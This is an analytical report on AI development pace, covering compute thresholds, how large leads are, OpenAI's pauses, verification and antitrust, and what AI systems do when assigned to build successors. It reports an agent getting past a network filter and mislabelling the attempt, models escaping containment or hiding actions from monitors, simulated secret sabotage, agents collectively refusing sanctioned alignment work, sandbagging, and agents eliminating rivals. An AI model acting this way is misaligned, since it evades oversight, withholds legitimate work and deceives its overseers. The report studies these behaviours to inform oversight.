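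These figures matter for laws that regulate models by training compute. Anthropic supported California's earlier safety law, SB 53, which set its threshold at 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish now warns that this threshold alone could miss highly capable models and that it left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026, the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes its training is more efficient. But if algorithms keep improving, a lower threshold would only postpone the problem. Lifland and colleagues worry about the same weakness in SB 27.

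Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* gives further reasons not to judge a model by the size of its training run. Training a model to reason can improve it more per operation than other training. Developers also spend computing power on related work, such as generating examples with one model to train another. And a model's abilities depend on the tools it has when people use it, including web search and software for running code.

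A cap on research compute may still be useful. It applies to all the chips a company uses for research, including those that run its AI agents and test ideas that fail, whereas a training threshold applies only to the operations that go into one model. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company could need an enormous number of experiments to learn how to train its best model with relatively few operations.

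Any measure also has to include unreleased models. Kaplan's charts show three such models from Anthropic, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A regulator who watched only product launches could not tell how fast the company was moving.

Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The research speedup is the most direct guide to an intelligence explosion because it reflects the strength of the feedback loop. It is also the hardest to measure. METR and Tadepalli, for example, disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

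## Whether anyone can slow down without being overtaken

A developer that adopts any of these restraints alone loses part of its lead over the next developer. In 2026 a leading company could apparently delay by weeks without being overtaken, and the United States as a whole could delay by some months. Nobody could delay by years without an agreement that included China, and the means of checking such an agreement only partly exist.

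### How a lead becomes room to slow down

Suppose the leading developer's nearest rival needs six months to get to where the leader is now. The leader can stop for six months before the rival catches up, or work at half speed for 12 months. Either way, it gives up six months of progress.

That is the best case for the leader, because the rival learns nothing from it. Real rivals copy published methods, train on the leader's outputs and sometimes steal. Let L be the lead in months, u the share of full speed at which the leader works, and v the rival's speed, where 1 is what the rival can manage by itself. The rival draws level after

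L / (v − u)

months. With a lead of six months, this gives:

| Rival's speed | Rival draws level if the leader stops | Rival draws level if the leader goes at half speed | Progress the leader gives up at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 1.25 | 4.8 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 | 4 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 4 months | 2 months |

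Copying also shrinks the lead of a developer that never slows down. A rival at speed 1.25 would close the six-month gap in two years even if the leader kept going at full speed, so slowing down would only make the leader lose its lead sooner. The formula probably exaggerates how fast a rival catches up with a leader that has stopped, since a stopped leader produces little new to copy.

A rival can erase a lead all at once by stealing a model or learning a single idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 7.2. That is about two years of ordinary progress in algorithms. A rival that learned of an idea half as valuable could wipe out a six-month lead, so a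 leader that wants room to slow down has to guard its research as well as its models.

### How large the leads are

American companies hold only short leads over one another, and the leader changes often. In September 2026, Karpf described Anthropic as the company winning the race. By late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, and in November it ranked an OpenAI model second. Elon Musk said on 10 November that his company's Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK. Since Opus 5.5 dates from September, his prediction would put the company roughly four or five months behind. Musk may be too optimistic, but the figure fits Bostrom's estimate that the leader is a few months ahead.

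These comparisons leave out unreleased models, such as Anthropic's strongest in November, so the true gaps could be wider or narrower than those in the rankings.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, a developer somewhere else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A lead therefore grows with the number of parties that slow down together:

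| Who slows down | Who catches up | Approximate room |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company | Weeks to a few months |
| All American companies | The nearest Chinese company | About six months |
| The United States and China | A developer in a third country | A couple of years |
| Every country | Nobody, if enforcement works | As long as the agreement lasts |

The six-month estimate is based on 2025 data and depends on benchmarks measuring the gap fairly. A model trained on a leading model's answers may do better on well-known tests than on new kinds of work. If so, the real gap is wider.

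Even so, the table shows why Amodei and Lifland disagree about the same lead. Amodei thinks America's advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. If every American developer adopted a 60-day waiting period, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimate would use up about four of the six months. Lifland wants a delay of many years, which no American lead could cover. Six months also wouldn't cover the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, unless China slowed down too.

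### Chip controls and distillation

The United States can lengthen its lead by slowing China down. Chinese companies had got round American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to chips overseas.

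If Moonshot was China's leading developer and its progress really halved, v would be 0.5. American companies could then stop for a year before Moonshot caught up, or slow to half speed and keep their lead indefinitely. This is close to the most chip controls could achieve. Longer gaps between releases do not necessarily mean slower progress, and Chinese companies can also use chips made in China.

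Amodei backs three bills on chips, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He also wants the United States to seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. These aims may conflict, because China has less reason to join a slowdown that would keep it in second place. Scher and colleagues instead propose an agreement with China as one of its two founders, and would direct export controls mainly at countries outside it.

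Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, narrows the gap instead. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

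A leader has some control over distillation, because a rival cannot train on the answers of a model it cannot query. Keeping the best model internal protects the lead but gives up revenue. A company that relied heavily on distillation would also probably find it easier to catch up with a leader than to pass it. If the official is right, a leader that paused would have less to fear from China than the narrow gap suggests.

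### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI slowed its research twice in 2026 without a promise from its rivals to do the same. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the first slowdown on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, because of the Hugging Face incident and because early tests suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities that the company's safety rules class as critical.

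Other parts of the slowdown lasted longer. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until engineers had moved it to more secure systems, and safety research came first. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported that the company was shifting resources towards safety.

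OpenAI writes that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the AI activity it watches. If a company monitored all its research agents this way, the same chips would do about 17% less work. Some safety measures therefore slow a developer for as long as it keeps them, even if it never announces a pause.

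The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI says the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and also covered evaluations of these models.

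OpenAI kept selling throughout. It had launched Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for the model had forced the company to stop taking new subscribers for its $200 tier. On 29 September, during the second pause, OpenAI unveiled a large set of products. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) adds that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors that day, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

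There is no clear sign that rivals gained. OpenAI still had the second-ranked model in November, and investors had not been scared off. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat in October and November, but a chip shortage or stronger competition could explain that just as well.

This is weak evidence that a company can slow down without losing much ground, because the two announced pauses added up to less than four weeks. Companies release major models weeks or months apart, so a delay that short could easily fail to show up in a ranking. OpenAI was also fixing a containment failure, which it might have had to do regardless of its rivals. The pauses do show that a leading company can stop for two weeks without an obvious collapse in its position, but they are little guide to what would happen if it paused for three months without an accident forcing it to.

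Investors also took Anthropic's first steps calmly. On 30 November, the company announced its 14-day wait and its delayed pretraining run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. However, the shares had been swinging widely, and the same announcement proposed a law that would slow every other American developer, which investors may have liked more than the delay.

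### Promises that depend on others

Beyond these small steps, companies mostly offer to slow down if others do. Siddiqui reports that at an OpenAI staff meeting in September, Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, but in June it supported stopping if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped too.

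This change makes sense if a company that pauses alone mainly hands its lead to someone less careful. It also makes the promise much less demanding, because a company that expects its rivals to refuse can offer to stop if they stop, and never have to do so. The offer is therefore weak evidence of how much delay the company would accept, though it makes an agreement easier to reach if the others turn out to be willing.

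If five developers each make a conditional promise to stop when the other four do, all five can stop on the same day. But each needs to know that the others really have stopped. Even if each developer independently had a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five would is only 59%. In the version of the two-developer game where a disaster counts as −100, going slow is the better choice only if the chance that the rival is secretly going fast is below one in three. Without some way to check, few companies could be confident that the chance is that low.

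The checks also have to be quick. Suppose everyone agrees to work at half speed, but one developer secretly works at full speed for four months before the others find out. It gains two months on them, enough to overtake a developer with a one-month lead but not one with a six-month lead. American companies are in a close race, so checks between them need to work within weeks, while checks between the United States and China could take somewhat longer.

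### How each side could check the other

There are four main ways to check a promise to slow down, and each misses something important:

| Means of checking | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside a company | A new model doing research before its waiting period ends, or a training run that the company had promised to delay | Work that the company hides from them, and everything at companies that do not let them in |
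| The audits in the White House accord | Safety controls that do not work | A company that is speeding up, since the accord sets no limit on speed |
| Reports of computing power | Large clusters of chips and large training runs | Small runs that use better algorithms, and the purpose of the work that AI agents do |
| International inspections | Undeclared data centres and forbidden training | Small secret projects that need few chips |

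Evaluators inside a company can see the most. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

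Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

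A law requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators, as Amodei proposes, would answer the complaint about authority. The team's small size matters less if the promise is narrow. Six people cannot follow the work of more than 5,000, but they can check whether anyone used a particular model for research during a particular fortnight, if the company's records are complete. The records may not be complete. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review at OpenAI, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

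Secrecy is a harder problem, because the evidence that best shows how fast a company is moving can also help its rivals move faster. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's assessment were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on what Anthropic had removed. Under this arrangement, evaluators see the details but rivals see only the conclusions, so it works only if the rivals trust the evaluators. OpenAI might accept METR's word about Anthropic, but China's government would have much less reason to.

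The White House accord covers more companies than Anthropic's arrangement but is less demanding. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees them all. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

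The accord could still help with pacing later. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and outside auditors who are already in place could check compliance with a speed limit if the companies or Congress adopted one.

Computing power is easier to count than research because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement that relies on this. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through supply records, power use and whistleblowers.

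Better algorithms would gradually make such limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and could then be developed without being monitored. They therefore want to ban research towards superintelligence as well. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so countries could verify the ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence.

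An intelligence explosion would make inspection much more difficult. Inspectors would first check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. But AI agents that do research are existing models, so their work can look like ordinary service to customers. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can do a large part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run models, which requires more intrusive checks. They wrote in November 2025 that their plan would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but six months later Claude was writing most of the new code at Anthropic.

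Inspections cannot prevent a country from openly leaving the agreement. Since the plan lets existing chips remain in use, a country that left might build superintelligence before others could respond. If the chips and chip factories were destroyed, building it could take a decade or more, but people would lose many of AI's existing benefits. Scher and colleagues rely on sanctions to deal with open violations and, if those fail, on other means of disrupting the project.

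They admit that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, that inspections might leak secrets and that the political will does not yet exist. They propose to build up to it in stages, starting with steps that increase trust and openness. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step of this kind.

### The antitrust obstacle

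American companies that agree to slow down together may also break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce because customers then get less or pay more. A joint promise to delay better models can look like such an agreement, even if the motive is safety.

On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had published his first essay on pacing days earlier, and Altman and Musk had responded favourably.

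The companies disagree about how much antitrust law limits their ability to coordinate. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and he has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety. Altman has said that work on safety does not need to wait for a waiver. Both could be right, because companies can share test results or security methods with little legal risk, but an agreement on when each may train or release a model comes much closer to what the law forbids.

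In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could use an exemption as cover for ordinary collusion, since a shared delay would also save them the expense of racing each other. Regulators could issue guidance more quickly and withdraw it more easily, but it might not protect companies from private lawsuits like the one in September.

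A law that sets the same speed limit for everyone avoids most of the problem, because companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with each other. A company that slows down by itself also faces less legal risk. Conditional promises are harder to handle. "We will stop if you do" is the most natural offer for a worried company to make, but competitors might also use it to open negotiations on an illegal deal. If the subscribers won, companies would have reason to stop making such offers in public.

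### What evidence would settle the question

A longer pause by a leading company would show how pausing affects its rivals' progress, provided that evaluators inside several companies gave the same tests to each company's best internal models before and after. If the leader stopped for three months and its lead shrank by three months, its rivals would have kept to their normal speed. A larger loss would suggest that they were copying the leader or winning over its staff and customers. A smaller loss would suggest that they had slowed down too or had been depending on the leader's work.

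METR's work at Anthropic showed that measurements of progress are very imprecise, so a pause would have to be long for its effect to be measurable. Anthropic's delay to its pretraining run will have too small an effect for anyone to learn much from it.

China may provide better evidence sooner. If Chinese companies fall behind in 2027 as they lose access to overseas chips and American models' outputs, then much of their speed depended on that access, and the United States has more than six months of room to slow down. If they keep pace, it has less than six months, and agreement with China becomes more urgent.

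The case for slowing down alone is also much stronger if rivals follow, but so far they have mostly just expressed approval. If a rival matched Anthropic's 14-day wait without being legally required to, and let evaluators confirm it, that would be better evidence that restraint is spreading than any number of favourable replies to Amodei's essays.

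## What AI systems do now when set to work on their successors

So far, AI systems mostly speed up research on their successors. Developers and outside researchers have recorded some refusals, and some sabotage in simulations. But where the reason is clear, the models objected to something about a particular task, not to the prospect of a more capable successor.

An AI system can influence the pace through how much effort it puts in, which experiments it chooses, what advice it gives, and whether it agrees to do the work. The evidence is strongest on the choice of experiments and weakest on advice.

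### What developers tell models to do

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, directly addresses hidden resistance. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) quotes several of its rules. They forbid Claude from sabotaging its tasks, "secretly withholding full effort" on them, or deceiving the people in charge. They also require Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Like the model specification in *SIGMA*, these rules allow a model to object openly. OpenAI publishes a similar document, its Model Spec, but Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini when Lynch and colleagues wrote.

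Sometimes a developer deliberately makes a model worse at AI development. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that make it less effective when customers ask for help with frontier AI development, such as building systems for pretraining. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that recent models can "accelerate their own development". An outsider who tested Fable 5 on this kind of work could easily mistake the company's policy for the model's own reluctance.

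### How hard they work

Anthropic's documents describe models being too zealous more often than not zealous enough. In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but that it had seen the model misbehave to finish difficult tasks. It also reported that, in rare cases, earlier versions had actively hidden what they were doing.

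In a later case, reported by IT之家, a Mythos 5 agent had to collect data from a web page although its rules forbade internet access. When the system blocked its first attempt, the agent found a way round the filter and described the second attempt in its written reasoning as a harmless connection test. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and concluded that the agent had deliberately looked for a way past the restriction. An agent like this seems more likely to cut corners than to stall. This fits the possibility that today's models aim mainly to finish the task they are given.

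Stalling would be harder to see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that developers would probably prevent catastrophic harm from "diffuse sandbagging", or slightly poor work spread over many tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that deliberate stalling would probably be detected over time, but doubts that anyone would catch poor work caused by a lack of motivation. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems clearly do some of this already, though probably too little to be a serious problem.

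There is good reason to doubt that a company would notice if an AI system's research ideas were slightly worse than they could have been. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites on three of those occasions. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Slightly worse research ideas would leave much less evidence than a break-in.

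Anthropic also worries mainly about AI systems doing poor safety research, which would make an intelligence explosion more dangerous without slowing it. Poor capabilities research would slow it, but the Risk Report's list of eight dangers includes this only when a model undermines research at other AI developers.

Test scores can't show whether models are stalling either. On Anthropic's test of whether a model could stand in for its researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the newer Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Mythos 5's lower score is consistent with stalling, but noise or a change in training could easily cause a drop of this size.

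### Sabotage in simulations

Lynch and colleagues looked for sabotage directly by placing 12 models in a fictional AI company. Each model worked as a research agent on a project that would weaken another model's capacity for introspection. The agent had already objected on grounds of AI welfare, and its managers had overruled it. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each model and had another AI system classify the results:

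| Model | Runs with secret sabotage | Runs with unauthorised changes that the model disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 each |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 each |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

Models overrode their managers in roughly two fifths of the runs, but nearly always told them they had done so. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which in one run let the team believe the experiment had gone as planned and admitted what it had done only when its manager asked very specific questions.

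These numbers do not show how often models sabotage real research. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5 in particular. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

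The results show that a leading model can secretly resist an order about AI research when it has a strong enough objection. This scenario did not test whether the wish to avoid being replaced would be strong enough.

Outside checks on Anthropic's evidence are still limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's case using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Since September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because the incidents in cybersecurity tests left the company less certain.

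### Which experiments they choose

Chips for experiments are scarce, so a model that chooses good experiments speeds up research even if it writes code no faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in 20 models. Each model received eight new research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model described an experiment, and a separate agent wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the result. The model then chose the next experiment, and repeated this process until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed. Every model worked with the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill could not affect the scores.

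Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem under the same limits, and the best attempt became the standard. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

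If software progress is proportional to research compute to the power 0.45, as in Tadepalli's formula, making every experiment count 2.3 times as much would speed up progress by about 45%. This also assumes that Opus 5.5 would be equally good at the much larger experiments that companies run, many of them at the same time.

It also assumes a clear measure of success, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multiplier for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had known the rule. But if Opus 5.5 lost as much, the 45% gain would shrink to about 6%.

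Models' speed at matching an expert's result is also improving faster than their ability to surpass it. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did another 1,600 or so experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts didn't invent anything new either, so the lack of novelty may reflect the problems as much as the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a similar finding from biology, where Mythos 5.2 tended to overestimate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

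TasteVal cannot distinguish a model that chooses badly by mistake from one that does so on purpose. The best human experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to pursue improvements that were due to chance. This was probably unintentional, though a model that wanted to waste chip time could do the same. Any deliberate stalling has been too weak to stop the leading model from overtaking the experts.

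Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend in research taste into the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. The model's probability that better taste alone could produce a singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as on their eight problems.

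Developers can partly control how well a model does research, without changing its goals, by setting how much computing power it has for thinking. Opus 5.0 chose better experiments when it had more. When Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking while experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient at 53% more cost, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include no gain.

### What they advise

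Models already advise researchers on what to try next, but there is little evidence on how they would advise a company on how fast to go. The nearest measure of their judgement is Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a different test from TasteVal. It contains 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. People agree with the researchers' choices about 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best of the models tested, agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest. With so few pairs, even 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

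A poor score here means that a developer can't yet point to a record of good judgement as a reason to follow a model's advice on safety. The model's judgement may still be good, since the researchers could be wrong.

Anthropic asked Claude for criticism of the company's risk assessment and published Claude's review in its Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz, the review raises the concern that a company that knows what it will measure tends to train its models to do well on those measures. Such criticism could slow a company down if it led to better tests, but it isn't a recommendation to stop.

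It is just as unclear what models would do to avoid being replaced. Anthropic found Mythos 5 somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helping the user above its own circumstances, but this doesn't show whether it would be willing to build its replacement.

Such findings are weak evidence about motives. Developers train models to talk about themselves in particular ways, and the training text includes a lot of human writing about how an AI might feel about being replaced. A model could also object to being replaced but never act on it, or work against its successor without mentioning it.

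### When they refuse

The clearest refusal during real research happened at Anthropic. Researchers had told a group of Claude agents to find training data that would make a model misaligned but that human reviewers would probably not flag. The agents worked largely unsupervised and shared a notebook. IT之家 reports that one of them expressed "discomfort" about evading safety monitoring and wrote its objection in the notebook. Others followed, and the agents collectively refused the task. Three days passed before a supervisor noticed the slow progress and found out why.

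Anthropic called the episode worrying and warned that such behaviour could cause more serious problems if it spread. The agent that first objected had acknowledged that the task was legitimate alignment research, so it had not simply misunderstood the task's purpose. The refusal delayed safety research without slowing progress in capabilities.

It also shows that one agent's doubts can spread to others without elaborate coordination. Salib expected AI systems to cooperate by reading each other's code, but here a shared notebook was enough. All the agents were Claude models with similar training, so models from rival companies might be harder to persuade.

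The Risk Report also describes agents competing with each other. Anthropic set several Mythos 5 agents to work on mathematics problems and accidentally made them share files, tools and a limited quota of calls to other software. Some agents "eliminated" others that were using the same resources and tried to avoid being eliminated themselves. The agents that hacked Hugging Face, by contrast, sacrificed themselves for their group, so copies can apparently act as rivals or as allies, depending on the task and what they have to share.

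Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused one of the eight problems in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details of the problems secret so that models can't train on them, which means outsiders can't judge whether the objection was reasonable. Excluding that problem for every model barely changed the two models' scores. A refusal also has little effect on the pace of research if a developer can give the task to another model.

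### What people do when they play AI systems

Stories of AI systems that hold out for better terms come from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, AI companies and AI systems and act out an intelligence explosion turn by turn. Some groups use *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The person playing an AI starts with certain values, which the other players may not know.

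In one exercise, all the AI systems were misaligned. Their players faced the successor alignment problem and declined to start an intelligence explosion because they did not think they could control the resulting superintelligences. In another exercise, an American AI refused to do more capabilities research until people it trusted were in charge of the AI companies, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. Its goal was a good future for people, but it did not believe the leadership shared that goal.

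In a third game, an aligned AI stalled openly. Whenever the Western governments tried to get more out of it, its player announced that it was holding back. The other players were horrified because they assumed it was misaligned. Its player explained only afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. Real developers could make the same mistake, since stalling looks much the same whatever the reason for it.

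These games are good for finding situations that planners have overlooked, but they are very weak evidence of what models will do. The players are people with lasting goals of their own, and many of them know the arguments about AI risk. Nobody can retrain them between turns or replace them with a more obedient copy. One participant thought the game with the American AI was unrealistic because it started with an optimistic mix of AI values. People also tend to retell the surprising games, so a handful of stories can't show how often players in the AI role hold back.

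### If AI researchers advised slowing down

If a company's models told its leaders that the next training run was too dangerous, the company might train them to stop objecting, as one reader of Manheim's essay feared. That would be a mistake even for a company that cared only about making good decisions.

For example, suppose that a training run is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that the models warn against 80% of dangerous runs and 20% of safe ones. After a warning, the chance of danger is 80%, and without one it is 20%. The company then trains the models to complain less, until they warn against only 20% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones. A warning still means an 80% chance of danger. But without a warning the chance is now 46%, close to the 50% it was before the models were consulted, so the company learns almost nothing when they don't warn.

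A company therefore has good reason to keep such warnings out of training and let outside evaluators read them. It should also decide in advance what it will do when one arrives, because by then it will have a strong incentive to explain the warning away.

Leaders would want to know whether models that warned about their successors were protecting people or themselves. They could ask models from other developers, or promise to preserve the current model and see whether its advice changed. But a self-interested warning can still be correct, because a misaligned model may fear its successor for the same reasons that people should. A model with good intentions may also be wrong. The reasons for a warning therefore matter more than the motive, and warnings are most useful when people can check them, such as a prediction that a particular test will fail.

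Some warnings will be too complicated to check quickly. The earlier formula for the loss from delay helps to show when a short pause would still be worthwhile. If the world loses 1% of everything at stake for each year of delay, a two-week pause loses about 0.04% and is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by one in 2,600. A developer in a race, who loses 35% for each year of delay, needs a reduction of about one in 75. So the developer will prefer to ignore many warnings that the world would want it to act on, which is a reason to give a regulator access to them.

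Another reader of Manheim's essay raised a harder problem for safety researchers, who are developing ways to get good work out of a model they don't trust, in settings where any single failure does little harm. A careless developer could use the same methods to make reluctant models work on capabilities. The reader did not think this was likely enough to justify abandoning the research, since early models may not refuse anyway. But if models' refusal to do this work might slow an explosion, better control over them could remove that obstacle.

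### How to tell the motives apart

The theories of AI motives make different predictions about when a model's effort should change, so developers could test them. They could give a model the same task many times and vary only what it believes about the situation:

| What changes | A model that fears for its goals | A model that cares about people | A model that cares only about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
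| The work will improve its successor, not an unrelated program | It works less well, unless it thinks waiting is riskier | It works less well if it thinks the successor is dangerous | No change |
| It learns that the successor will share its goals | It works willingly | It still holds back if people are in danger | No change |
| It learns that a careless rival is about to overtake | It may gamble and work harder | It may work harder if it thinks its own company is safer | No change |

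Detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 45% would take about 1,600 attempts under each condition. Opus 5.5's runs in TasteVal cost $282 each, so at that price the comparison would cost about $900,000. A large developer could afford that, and shorter tasks would be much cheaper. The 20 runs per model in the sabotage simulations could only have revealed much larger differences.

The greatest difficulty is that a model may recognise the test. If it does, a lack of change could mean that it has no lasting goals or that it is hiding them. Developers could reduce this problem by examining the model's ordinary work, where they have far more data and the model has less reason to suspect a test.

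One way to detect stalling would be to compare the experiments a model proposes with the results it expects. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the limit set by random variation. If a model working on its successor regularly proposed experiments it could have predicted would fail, but did not do this on other projects, that would be much stronger evidence of stalling than anything it said about its feelings.
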